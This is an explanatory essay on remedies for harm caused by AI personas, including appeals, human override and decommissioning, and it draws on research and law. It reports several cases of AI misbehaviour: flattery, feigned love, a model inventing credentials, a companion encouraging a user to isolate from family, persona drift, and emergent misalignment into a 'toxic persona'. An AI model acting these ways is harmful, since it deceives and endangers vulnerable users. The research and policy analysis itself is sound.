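# Remedies for harm caused by AI personas: appeal, human override and the power to switch a persona off

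## What an AI persona is, who controls it and how it can do harm

An AI persona is the stable character that an AI system presents to the people who use it. Most assistants and chatbots run on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text and can write in almost any voice. Companies narrow that range to a character with a recognisable manner and often a name, such as a patient homework tutor or a girlfriend who asks about the user's day. Some of these products are companion chatbots, which a company builds or a user adapts for a continuing social or emotional relationship.

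In a survey of 2,028 British adults conducted before an experiment, 33% said they had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of them had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, not one designed for the purpose.

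People harmed by a persona might want any of three remedies. An appeal is a request for someone who can change the outcome to review a harm or a decision and give reasons. An override is a human act that replaces, corrects or interrupts a persona's behaviour while the system stays in service. Decommissioning takes a persona out of service for everyone, temporarily or for good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology names all three for AI systems in general in its AI Risk Management Framework, in a passage reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. These remedies are harder to apply to personas, because a persona is usually not one object with one owner.

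### The layers of a persona

The bottom layer is the trained character. After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of a pirate or a pharmacist. The developer, the company that trains the model, then teaches it to play a helpful, honest and harmless assistant by default. Developers do this with sample conversations, rewards for the answers that human raters prefer, and training against written principles. Many now call this work character training when it aims to shape the manner of the answers. It needs little data. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on them. Two passes through the data produced most of the gain in warmth.

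The system prompt is layered on top of the trained character. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything, and it is usually written by the deployer, the company or institution that puts the system to use. Companion platforms add a character description with a name, a backstory and a way of speaking, which an ordinary user may have written. Character.AI built its service around characters that users make. It had 20 million monthly users, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026).

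One model can carry thousands of personas because the software changes only the text that it places in front of the conversation. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, are the same for every user. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted each of three models to play 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, using five short system prompts per role. Creating a new persona takes about a paragraph of writing. An operator can also remove one persona without affecting the others, whereas a change to the character trained into the model affects all of them.

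A further layer is memory, meaning notes on the user or past conversations that the software feeds back to the model. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, compared the code of four open-source companions with that of four open-source assistants and found that the companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship. Stored material can make the character more prone to flattery. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as deference to a user's stored beliefs on questions where those beliefs are irrelevant. Evidence on how much memory matters is mixed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with the user in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, and Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats mostly made no difference to how participants rated or used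 the AI.

Last come user settings, such as a choice between a friendly and a professional tone.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained character | The model's weights after training | Developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Deployer |
| Character description | Name, backstory, manner | Maker of the character, within the platform's rules |
| Memory | Notes on the user, past chats | Deployer, with whatever editing it allows the user |
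| User settings | Tone, name, voice | User, from the deployer's menu |

In practice, the roles in the table can overlap or be split. One company may be both developer and deployer. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for anyone involved in building, deploying or running a simulated character, and notes that the role may be split between engineers, project managers and executives. It also allows for one person holding several roles. Someone who builds a companion at home on top of a commercial model is its user, its maker and in a sense its deployer, while the model's developer still controls the weights. Of the ten such builders whom Feng and colleagues interviewed, six had no programming experience when they began.

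The control someone nominally has over a persona can also differ from the control they have in practice. Suppose a user asks a companion not to send messages at night. Code that blocks messages after ten o'clock will stop them, but a prompt instruction to respect the user's wishes might not. Nobody can tell from the conversation which one the builder chose. Feng and colleagues found both kinds of limit in both companions and assistants.

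### Character traits inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and many character traits seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Chen and colleagues used this in 2025 to extract what they called persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start from a plain description of a trait, collect activations from contrasting sets of answers, and subtract one average from the other. Adding a positive multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues also reported that a model's shift along such a vector during further training correlates strongly with the trait in its answers.

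Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to whole characters. They averaged each model's activations for each role it played, then found the main direction in which the roles varied. In all three models, this direction ran from figures like bards and ghosts to figures like consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant near the consultants and reviewers. They used the name Assistant Axis for the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average for the other roles.

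A model's position on this axis changes in conversation. With simulated users, the three models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn, though distant personas are not always harmful. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from that end. The researchers then set a minimum value, τ, for an activation's component along the axis, raising any lower value to τ and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This cut harmful answers to prompts that use a role to get round a model's safeguards by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability.

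These were mid-sized models with public weights, well behind the leading commercial ones, but *ContextEcho* (2026) also reports drift in 23 frontier models from 10 organisations during long coding sessions. The amount varied a great deal, and one model hardly drifted. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space, a common practice in long sessions, did not reliably undo the drift.

The cause of drift is less settled. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work in which a system prompt loses influence within as few as eight rounds, possibly because it makes up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to. Lu and colleagues, whose models had no system prompt in these conversations, found that the user's latest message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn. Both accounts could be true, since the first concerns a character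 written in a prompt and the second a character made by training. Under either account, the opening exchange gives anyone investigating a complaint only weak evidence about the rest of the conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested companion-style models in seven-turn dialogues and found that, of the dialogues that ended up unsafe, only 16% had become so at the first reply.

Training can accidentally change a character further. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same result by training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They searched 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o for the cause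 and found a handful that resemble characters, most importantly a "toxic persona". Turning that feature up made a normal model give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in a retrained model.

Harmful personas seem to originate in human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows, for one model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that the structure underlying such a persona exists before the harmful training starts, and that blocking it during training prevents broad misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces such features in four other open models to web texts about villains and domination.

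So a deployer that retrains a model for one narrow job may change its character without meaning to. Studies differ on how easily the change can be undone. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after harmless retraining, the problem no longer appeared in general tests but remained on prompts that resembled the original bad data. The later result is a reason to be cautious about any repair confirmed only by general tests.

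### What counts as persona harm

Persona harm is caused by the character a system presents, rather than by a single wrong fact in its output. The main forms are flattery, pretended love, false authority, hostility and encouraging users to become dependent.

Flattery is the harm with the best evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether harm has occurred.

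In transcripts from Lu and colleagues, AI models feign love and claim false authority. As a simulated user in distress grew attached to it, Meta's Llama model wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". The researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen to act as a debugger and pushed it away from its assistant character. It then called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of software experience.

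An AI persona may do more harm by agreeing with users than by being hostile to them. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation* tested Character.AI with nine simulated users across 25 scenarios and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. Harm was most frequent when the chatbot supported and mirrored a user who had expressed a risky intention or a harmful belief. Tests of Replika, another companion app, had similar results.

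### The swap test

One way to distinguish harm caused by a persona from other failures is to test whether the same model would still cause the harm in a neutral character. If it would not, the persona is at least part of the cause. Otherwise, the fault lies elsewhere, and removing the persona will not fix it.

Consider a companion that draws a lonely person away from everyone else. In one conversation from Lu and colleagues, a simulated user confided a trauma to Qwen and finally announced that they would never talk to anyone else again. The reply promised "I will be with you forever". The researchers then replayed the same user messages with the model held near its assistant character. The replies were still supportive, but they steered the user towards other people. The harm went away with the character, so it counts as persona harm. (The researchers do not say that the second set of replies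 was the best possible care, and the test does not require it to be.)

Suppose a cheerful history tutor gives the wrong year for a treaty because the model learned the wrong year. A neutral character would make the same mistake, so the pupil needs a correction but has no grounds for complaint about the persona.

Many real complaints will fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a user tells a warm, sympathetic persona that they are feeling low, and asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It cannot, and most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one may answer that it is "fascinating". This example comes from the Oxford Internet Institute's web page (2026) on the finished version of the warmth study. That version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), compares five models before and after warmth training,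 which is close to a large-scale swap test. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Training two of the models and GPT-4o in a cold style on the same conversations caused no comparable rise, which suggests that the extra errors came from warmth and not from retraining in general.

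There may be no way to know whether a single answer, such as the one about coughing, was persona harm. The average relative rise in errors was about 60%. If warmth only ever adds errors, roughly five in eight of a warm model's mistakes would have happened anyway, though the share differs between tasks. An investigator could learn more by running the same conversation many times in each character and comparing how often the error occurs. One replay is not enough because a model's answers vary from run to run. At one point in another transcript from Lu and colleagues, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport on only half of the attempts.

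A bigger difficulty is defining "neutral". A flat tone is not enough. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately and found that the effects of flattery depended on whether the reply endorsed the user, and that a warm or machine-like style made no difference. The default assistant is not a safe baseline either. All 11 models in that study were ordinary production models, and a flattering companion would seem blameless if it were compared with an assistant that also flatters. It seems better to define neutral relative to the complaint, as a character that lacks the particular trait at issue. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they added or subtracted a vector for "relationship-seeking" behaviour in a Llama model, which gave them versions both warmer and colder than its default.

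If the investigator changes one layer at a time, the test can also show who is able to fix the problem. If a new system prompt removes the harm, the deployer can fix it alone. If the harm persists with a new prompt and an empty memory, the trained character is the likely source, and only the developer can change that. Sometimes more than one layer can produce the same harm. In the earlier version of their study, Ibrahim and colleagues also used the system prompt alone to ask two models to be warm. Errors rose again, though less consistently, by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in the other when users stated false beliefs. Users can rarely run such a comparison themselves because they can't see the system prompt or access the model's internals.

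### Distress, risk of harm and realised harm

Whether the persona caused something and how serious it was are separate questions. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026), a study based on interviews with companion users, distinguishes three grades of negative experience. Negative affect is frustration or irritation that any product can cause, and is not harm in itself. Risk of harm is a condition that may lead to injury over time, such as deepening dependence or a weakening grip on reality. Realised harm is harm that has already happened.

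Distress is hard to grade. A user who is upset for an evening because a chatbot was curt has suffered negative affect, but Eom and colleagues' example of realised harm is the distress people feel when a platform removes their companion. The two judgements are compatible if the grade depends on severity and duration, which seems the sensible reading. On that reading, switching off a harmful persona can itself do realised harm to the people attached to it.

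Much of the best evidence falls in the middle grade. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 participants each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and increased people's wish for AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect, good or bad, on emotional or social health. However, about one extra person for every 23 exposed came to want the AI more while liking it less, or one in 11 when the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters. This pattern is a risk of harm, not yet a realised harm, and it was found in a sample of the general public over a single month. The trial provides little evidence about people who are already in crisis, whose cases have reached the courts.

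It also shows why this grade is poorly suited to individual complaints. Of the participants, 23% showed the wanting-without-liking pattern, including some who had talked to the cold versions. None of them could have worked out from their own chat history whether the persona was responsible. That required a comparison between groups, and outside a trial, the developer's or deployer's staff are best placed to make one.

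## Who can demand a remedy: duties, rights and powers

Someone who suspects that a persona has harmed them usually needs the developer or deployer to act, because it holds the logs and the system prompt and can switch the persona off. Whether the person can make anyone act depends on what kind of right they have. A law that grants a right to complain, a right to switch a chatbot off or a right to keep an AI companion may grant neither of the other two.

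### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) divided rights into four basic kinds. Each is a relation between two parties, so a right held by one has a counterpart for the other. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), which uses Hohfeld's word "privilege" for a liberty.

| Kind of right | What it means for the holder | Counterpart | Persona example |
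|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else has a duty to the holder | Duty | A user whose contract promises a review of complaints |
| Liberty | The holder has no duty not to do something | No claim | A company that may rename its chatbot as it likes |
| Power | The holder can change someone's rights or duties | Liability (exposure to the change) | A regulator that can order a company to withdraw a persona |
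| Immunity | Someone else cannot change the holder's rights or duties | Disability (lack of the power) | A platform that no single user can order to delete a character |

Everyday rights usually combine several of these. The owner of a computer has a liberty to use it, a claim that others leave it alone, powers to lend or sell it, and an immunity against other people giving it away.

An appeal is mainly a claim to a hearing and to reasons. It also includes a small power, since filing the complaint creates the duty to review it. The reviewer needs a power too, because a complaint form is not an appeal if the staff who read it cannot change anything.

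An override is a power to change how a persona behaves. To be effective, it needs both authority and practical ability. Powers in Hohfeld's sense concern authority, like that of a ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck. A person can have authority without practical ability, or the reverse. A school counsellor might be able to pause a tutor persona from a dashboard but have no authority over whether it stays paused, while another might have that authority under school policy but no dashboard.

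The company that runs a persona normally has a liberty to decommission it, subject to its contracts. A court or regulator may have a power to order the decommissioning. A harmed user will rarely have either, and can at most hope for a claim requiring an authority to use its power. Users attached to the persona would want an immunity against its removal.

### Duties that no individual can invoke

Although every claim implies a duty, some duties are owed to no one in particular. Rich people may have a duty to give to charity, for example, without owing the money to any particular person. By contrast, breaking a duty to a particular person wrongs that person, which normally calls for an apology and compensation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

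Even a duty written to protect one named person may give that person no claim. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Gonzales* (2005), Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. By her account, which the Court assumed to be true, he took their three daughters and the police ignored her requests for help over several hours. He murdered the children. Colorado law said officers "shall arrest" a person who violates such an order, or seek a warrant. The Court still held that she had no entitlement to enforcement protected by the Constitution's due process clause. The majority doubted that the duty was mandatory, given how much discretion police have always had, and added that even a mandatory duty would not necessarily have been owed to her. It noted that the statute let her "initiate" civil contempt proceedings and "request" criminal ones,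 but gave her no say over arrests.

European data protection law entitles a complainant to a proper investigation, but not necessarily to the penalty they ask for. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21* (2024) concerns a German savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorisation. The customer complained to the regional data protection authority, which decided to take no action, and he then asked a court to make it fine the bank. The judges held that an authority need not use its corrective powers when the breach does not require it. But under the full text, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), the authority must investigate a complaint with due diligence, tell the complainant the outcome, act where a measure is appropriate,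 necessary and proportionate, and defend its decision before a court with full powers of review. This seems a good model for complaints about personas, where the complainant may correctly identify a problem but ask for the wrong remedy.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines how North Carolina governs the AI systems that the state itself uses. The title borrows the economist Amartya Sen's terms for formal rules and for what those rules deliver to people. The researchers collected 49 documents, 31 from North Carolina and one from each of 18 other states. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the council released a strategic roadmap in July 2026 and four after. Language models proposed labels for passages, and researchers checked them. Only human readers judged legal force, recording whether each provision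 was in effect on 8 September 2026 and whether it created a duty for an agency or a right for the person affected.

They found that the rules that let the state keep track of its own AI were already in effect, and these required agencies to keep inventories and set up oversight teams. Agencies also had to notify people whom AI might affect, but the same policy said it did not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable" against the state. There were only recommendations for ways to challenge or correct a decision, such as a public feedback channel due in December 2026. No document in effect gave residents an AI-specific right to learn that an agency had used AI, to challenge the AI's role or to have an error corrected.

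Ordinary law fills part of this gap. Someone who applies for public assistance in North Carolina can appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court. But people who do not know that AI was involved have little reason to raise it. The interviews suggest that notice and record-keeping came first because a governor can order inventories alone, whereas enforceable rights need the legislature and a complaints process needs staff that agencies lack. One council member contrasted the strategic roadmap, which contains recommendations, with the budget, which contains mandates.

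This study covers one state's public services and included no interviews with residents, so it can't show how common the pattern is or whether it harmed anyone. It does show that counting AI rules is a poor way to measure protection. A law can also fall between a bare agency duty and a right that a person can enforce in court. Colorado's 2026 AI law, for example, gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce them.

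### Four questions about any stop

Even a clear legal right to have a persona stopped leaves much undecided. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that lawmakers have thought too much about the "kill switch" as a device and too little about the institutions around it. Perez asks four questions: what can be interrupted, who may do it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The paper is mainly about AI agents that act through software tools, not chatbots, but Perez offers the questions as a test for any stop mechanism.

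Suppose a companion platform hosts a persona called Wren, which one user wrote and several thousand others talk to. Wren runs on another company's model. Dana, who recently divorced, talks to Wren every night. Her sister Ruth sees messages on Dana's phone in which Wren describes Ruth as jealous and controlling and encourages Dana to stop answering her calls. Ruth complains to the platform. Dana objects to the complaint because she feels Wren is the only one who listens to her.

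Wren could be interrupted in several ways. The platform could pause Wren for Dana alone, clear its memory of her, rewrite the character description so that it stops criticising users' relatives, or remove Wren for everyone. The model's developer could retrain the model, which would affect every persona that runs on it. If the available tools are not precise enough, the remedy also affects people it was not meant for. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and, as Perez recounts, the company withdrew them from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

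Dana is free to stop talking to Wren, and Ruth has no say over it. Wren's author can edit the character within the platform's rules, and the platform's staff can overrule the author. But perhaps nobody has a duty to decide between Dana's wishes and Ruth's worries. If so, the complaint may go unread even though several people could act on it.

Ruth's screenshots show that Wren produced these messages at least once. That is enough reason for someone to review the conversation, and perhaps to block this behaviour during the review. Removing Wren for thousands of people should require stronger evidence, such as repeated swap tests showing that the character tends to turn users against their families. It seems reasonable to require more evidence for a stop that affects more people or is harder to reverse.

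The hardest question here is whose knowledge counts. Ruth knows how Dana lived before Wren, Dana knows what the conversations mean to her, the platform has the logs, and a clinician could judge whether Dana's isolation is dangerous. If only the platform's technical staff have a say, they may find that Wren broke no content rule and miss that Dana no longer sees her family. If Ruth's word is enough, a sister who really is controlling could use the complaint to cut Dana off from a source of support. A fair reviewer would have to hear both Ruth and Dana.

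### Who might complain

Standing means that a court, regulator or company recognises someone as entitled to bring a complaint. Users can establish it most easily because they usually have an agreement with the deployer, took part in the conversation, and can often produce the transcript. Some have already sued on their own behalf. One, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

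But a user may not want to complain, as with Dana, and rights theorists disagree about what follows. According to will theorists, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, including the option of waiving it. On that view, if the platform's duty is to Dana, she can release the platform from it. Interest theorists hold that rights exist to protect the holder's interests, which allows for some rights that nobody can waive. The interest theory seems to fit the gravest persona harms better, because a persona that encourages suicide may also have persuaded the user that nothing is wrong.

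The interest theory also fits children better than the will theory, which has trouble explaining how an infant, who cannot control anyone's duties, could have rights at all. On the interest theory, the child has the claim and a parent can bring it, which also limits what the parent may demand. A mother who seeks a remedy because a persona is coaching her 13-year-old son to starve himself is enforcing his claim. But a father who wants a persona removed because it reassured his daughter about being gay is pursuing his own interest, and a reviewer should hear from the daughter separately.

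Bereaved relatives can bring two kinds of claim, one for their own loss and one that the dead person would have had. US lawsuits often combine them. After Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother and himself in August 2025, each death led to a separate suit that included both kinds of claim. A federal judge let the suit over Soelberg's own death go ahead alongside the other, according to Daily Journal (2026). A judge has also allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI over her child's death to proceed, according to the Center for Humane Technology, which welcomed the ruling. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. None of these steps settles whether the companies are liable.

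An override comes too late for a bereaved parent, but an appeal could still produce an account of what happened. Many parents would also want the persona changed or removed so that it does not hurt another child. Because that demand is meant to protect strangers, it works better as a request to an authority than as a personal claim.

People whom a persona defames or imitates may never have used the system, and may learn of the harm only from someone else. Their lack of a contract should not count against them, because some claims hold against everyone, such as a child's claim not to be abused. The appropriate remedy depends on what the persona did. If it invents a criminal conviction for a local doctor, it may be enough to correct the statement and block its repetition. If someone has built a persona to pose as the doctor, removal is the natural remedy because the character itself is the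 problem. Satire of a politician that nobody could mistake for the real person should probably be allowed to stay.

North Carolina already has a similar remedy for images. People who appear in realistic AI-made versions of private images can sue for damages and for an order to destroy the image. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that this remedy deals with an intentional offender and a named victim, while for harms from the state's own AI there have so far been only recommendations. When an ordinary assistant drifts into a harmful character, there is no obvious offender either, which may make lawmakers slower to provide a remedy.

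Non-users harmed by a user have the most disputed standing. The estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). Someone in her position has no conversation of their own to complain about. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also asked a US court to dismiss suits brought by victims of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and their families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

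In Hohfeld's terms, a stranger has a claim only if the company had a duty to that stranger, and a strong interest does not create that duty. If your spouse has a winning lottery ticket, you may have a strong interest in the payout, but the lottery's duty is to your spouse. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Cornell that a person who overhears a lie, acts on it and comes to harm is wronged by the lie, even though the liar had no duty of honesty to them. A stranger whom a persona helped to endanger is in a similar position.

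The case for standing is clearer when the stranger is an identifiable target. In April 2026 a California judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay locked until 6 May, at the request of a former girlfriend who feared he would use it to plan violence. The judge also told OpenAI, which had suspended the account just before the suit, to give her lawyers the chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order protected her by interrupting the service for only one user. A company can also meet a duty to a known target far more easily than a duty to anyone a user might one day hurt.

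Institutions can be claimants too. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). An institution can pay for experts, and it may notice patterns that individuals miss. A school where 600 pupils use the same tutor persona could spot a problem that any one family would mistake for a bad day. But the school might also want to remove a persona that tells pupils how to complain about their teachers. It should be able to complain about its own losses and pass on evidence from its pupils, without replacing them as claimants.

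### The case for individual rights

Regulators could handle all of this under duties to the public at large. The argument for also giving affected people rights of their own has four premises:

1. Persona harm happens in private conversations, and the user or someone close to them is often the first to notice it.
2. An authority with only a general duty may lawfully decline to act on a particular case.
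3. A person with no claim cannot do much about that refusal.
4. Someone who suffers serious harm should be able to get a reasoned answer from a person who can change the outcome.

If these are right, the affected person should have a claim to a hearing, first against the company and then before a public body.

The first premise is true of noticing harm but less so of explaining it, as the four-week companionship trial showed. It therefore supports a right to an investigation, but not a right to have one's own diagnosis accepted. The Castle Rock and savings bank cases support the second and third premises. The bank's customer could challenge the authority's decision in court because he had a claim to a proper investigation, whereas Gonzales had no comparable claim. Gaikwad and colleagues accept that agency duties can work without private rights, so the important question is who can act when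 those duties fail.

The fourth premise is moral. On what philosophers call demand theories, a right is something a person can insist on instead of begging for. Regulators seem unlikely to have the staff and information to find most cases themselves, because only a person and a machine see the conversations. If regulators could find most cases, a strict consequentialist might have a good objection, which is that only the amount of harm matters and individual rights are a distraction if regulators alone would prevent more of it.

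The argument supports a strong claim to an appeal and a weaker claim to an override in one's own conversations. It does not show that an individual should be able to have a persona switched off on request, because that would take the persona away from every other user, whose interests also count. For decommissioning, it supports only a claim to have an authority consider the request properly.

One objection is the cost of hearings, since a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users and even a small rate of complaint would produce a great many. Defenders of rights often answer, following Holmes and Sunstein, that enforcing any right costs public money, and that even the right not to be assaulted needs police and courts. This is true, but it shows only that the alternatives also cost something. A better answer is to match the hearing to the harm, so that a complaint about an irritating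 tone could get an automatic change of settings, while a credible risk to someone's life should get a human reviewer quickly.

Critics may also fear too many complaints, including campaigns by people who simply dislike a persona. Perez uses an escalator's stop button to show the risk of giving everyone a power, since anyone can press it and an unnecessary stop can injure riders. A complaint, however, can trigger a review without stopping anything. People may also fail to press a stop button when they should. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes riders passed him without anyone pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. One accident is weak evidence of how often people complain about chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that an easy remedy will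 be overused.

Unequal access is a more serious problem. Complaining takes time, confidence and a sense that something is wrong, and the people whom a persona harms most may have none of these. Representatives can help, and EU data protection law, for instance, lets organisations as well as individuals bring complaints. But some people will have no one to speak for them, and some harms are spread so thinly that no individual can show they were harmed. An individual right does little about those harms, which require a regulator that can obtain the company's data on whole groups of users and act before anyone complains.

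## Appeal: who reviews a complaint about a persona

Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button under each reply that sends feedback to the company, but nobody has to answer it or act on it. A real appeal has five parts: a record of what happened, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, reasons for the decision, a deadline, and the power to change the outcome. The law already provides several of these for decisions such as a refused loan, but much less for what a persona says to a user over weeks or months.

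### The five parts of an appeal

A reviewer needs more than the transcript, because the same message to a persona can get a different reply after the deployer edits the system prompt or the developer updates the model. The record also has to include the versions of the prompt and model that were running at the time, the character description, the memory and the user's settings. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a new law on automated decisions, is a useful model. It requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision, and mentions version identifiers and changelogs as examples.

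Under the same law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its main limitations and the main factors behind its output, though the deployer can keep source code and model weights secret.

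A reviewer's independence is harder to define for persona complaints because there may be no original decision-maker to be independent of. Probably nobody at the company decided that a companion should insult a user's sister. But the reviewer should not report to the people who designed the character or to those whose targets depend on how long users keep talking, because both groups have something to defend.

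Reasons show the complainant whether the reviewer understood the problem, and they give an outside body something to check. A deadline stops a company from rejecting complaints by never answering them.

The power to change the outcome may be missing most often. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that the analysis retained. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. These figures depend on which incidents people reported and how the models coded them. But most persona harm is informational, so a company can probably change a harmful character in most cases if someone has the authority to make it do so.

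### Rights that attach to decisions

The best-known right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant has a specific decision to contest.

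Dana, whose companion Wren encouraged her to stop answering her sister's calls, can't point to a single message that decided anything about her. If Wren harmed her, it did so through months of nightly replies, many of which would look harmless on their own. A lawyer could argue that each reply is automated processing of Dana's data, and that together the replies affected her as much as a refused loan would. The EU's Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself be a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. But in that case a particular contract depended on the score. In Dana's case, it is hard to say what a human would reconsider other than the whole relationship.

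Other GDPR rights would help her more. She can ask for a copy of her chats and of the companion's notes about her, demand corrections, and complain to a data protection authority. These steps help build a record, but they don't oblige anyone to judge the character.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation from a deployer that used a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them, for example in recruitment or credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay makes little difference to Dana, because Wren makes no such decisions.

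Article 85 is broader because it lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the act. Dana's sister Ruth could use it even though she has never talked to Wren, but she would have to identify a breach. The most promising candidate is the ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle her to a ruling on Wren.

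Colorado's law sets out the procedure in more detail but has a similar gap. From 1 January 2027, people can request a human review after an adverse outcome in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, could delay the start. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date on 20 November.

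Colorado's law excludes chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations, as long as nobody markets or configures them for the decisions it covers and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the law. It also excludes routine "classroom personalization", which probably covers many tutor personas. Even where the law applies, the deployer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix seems possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

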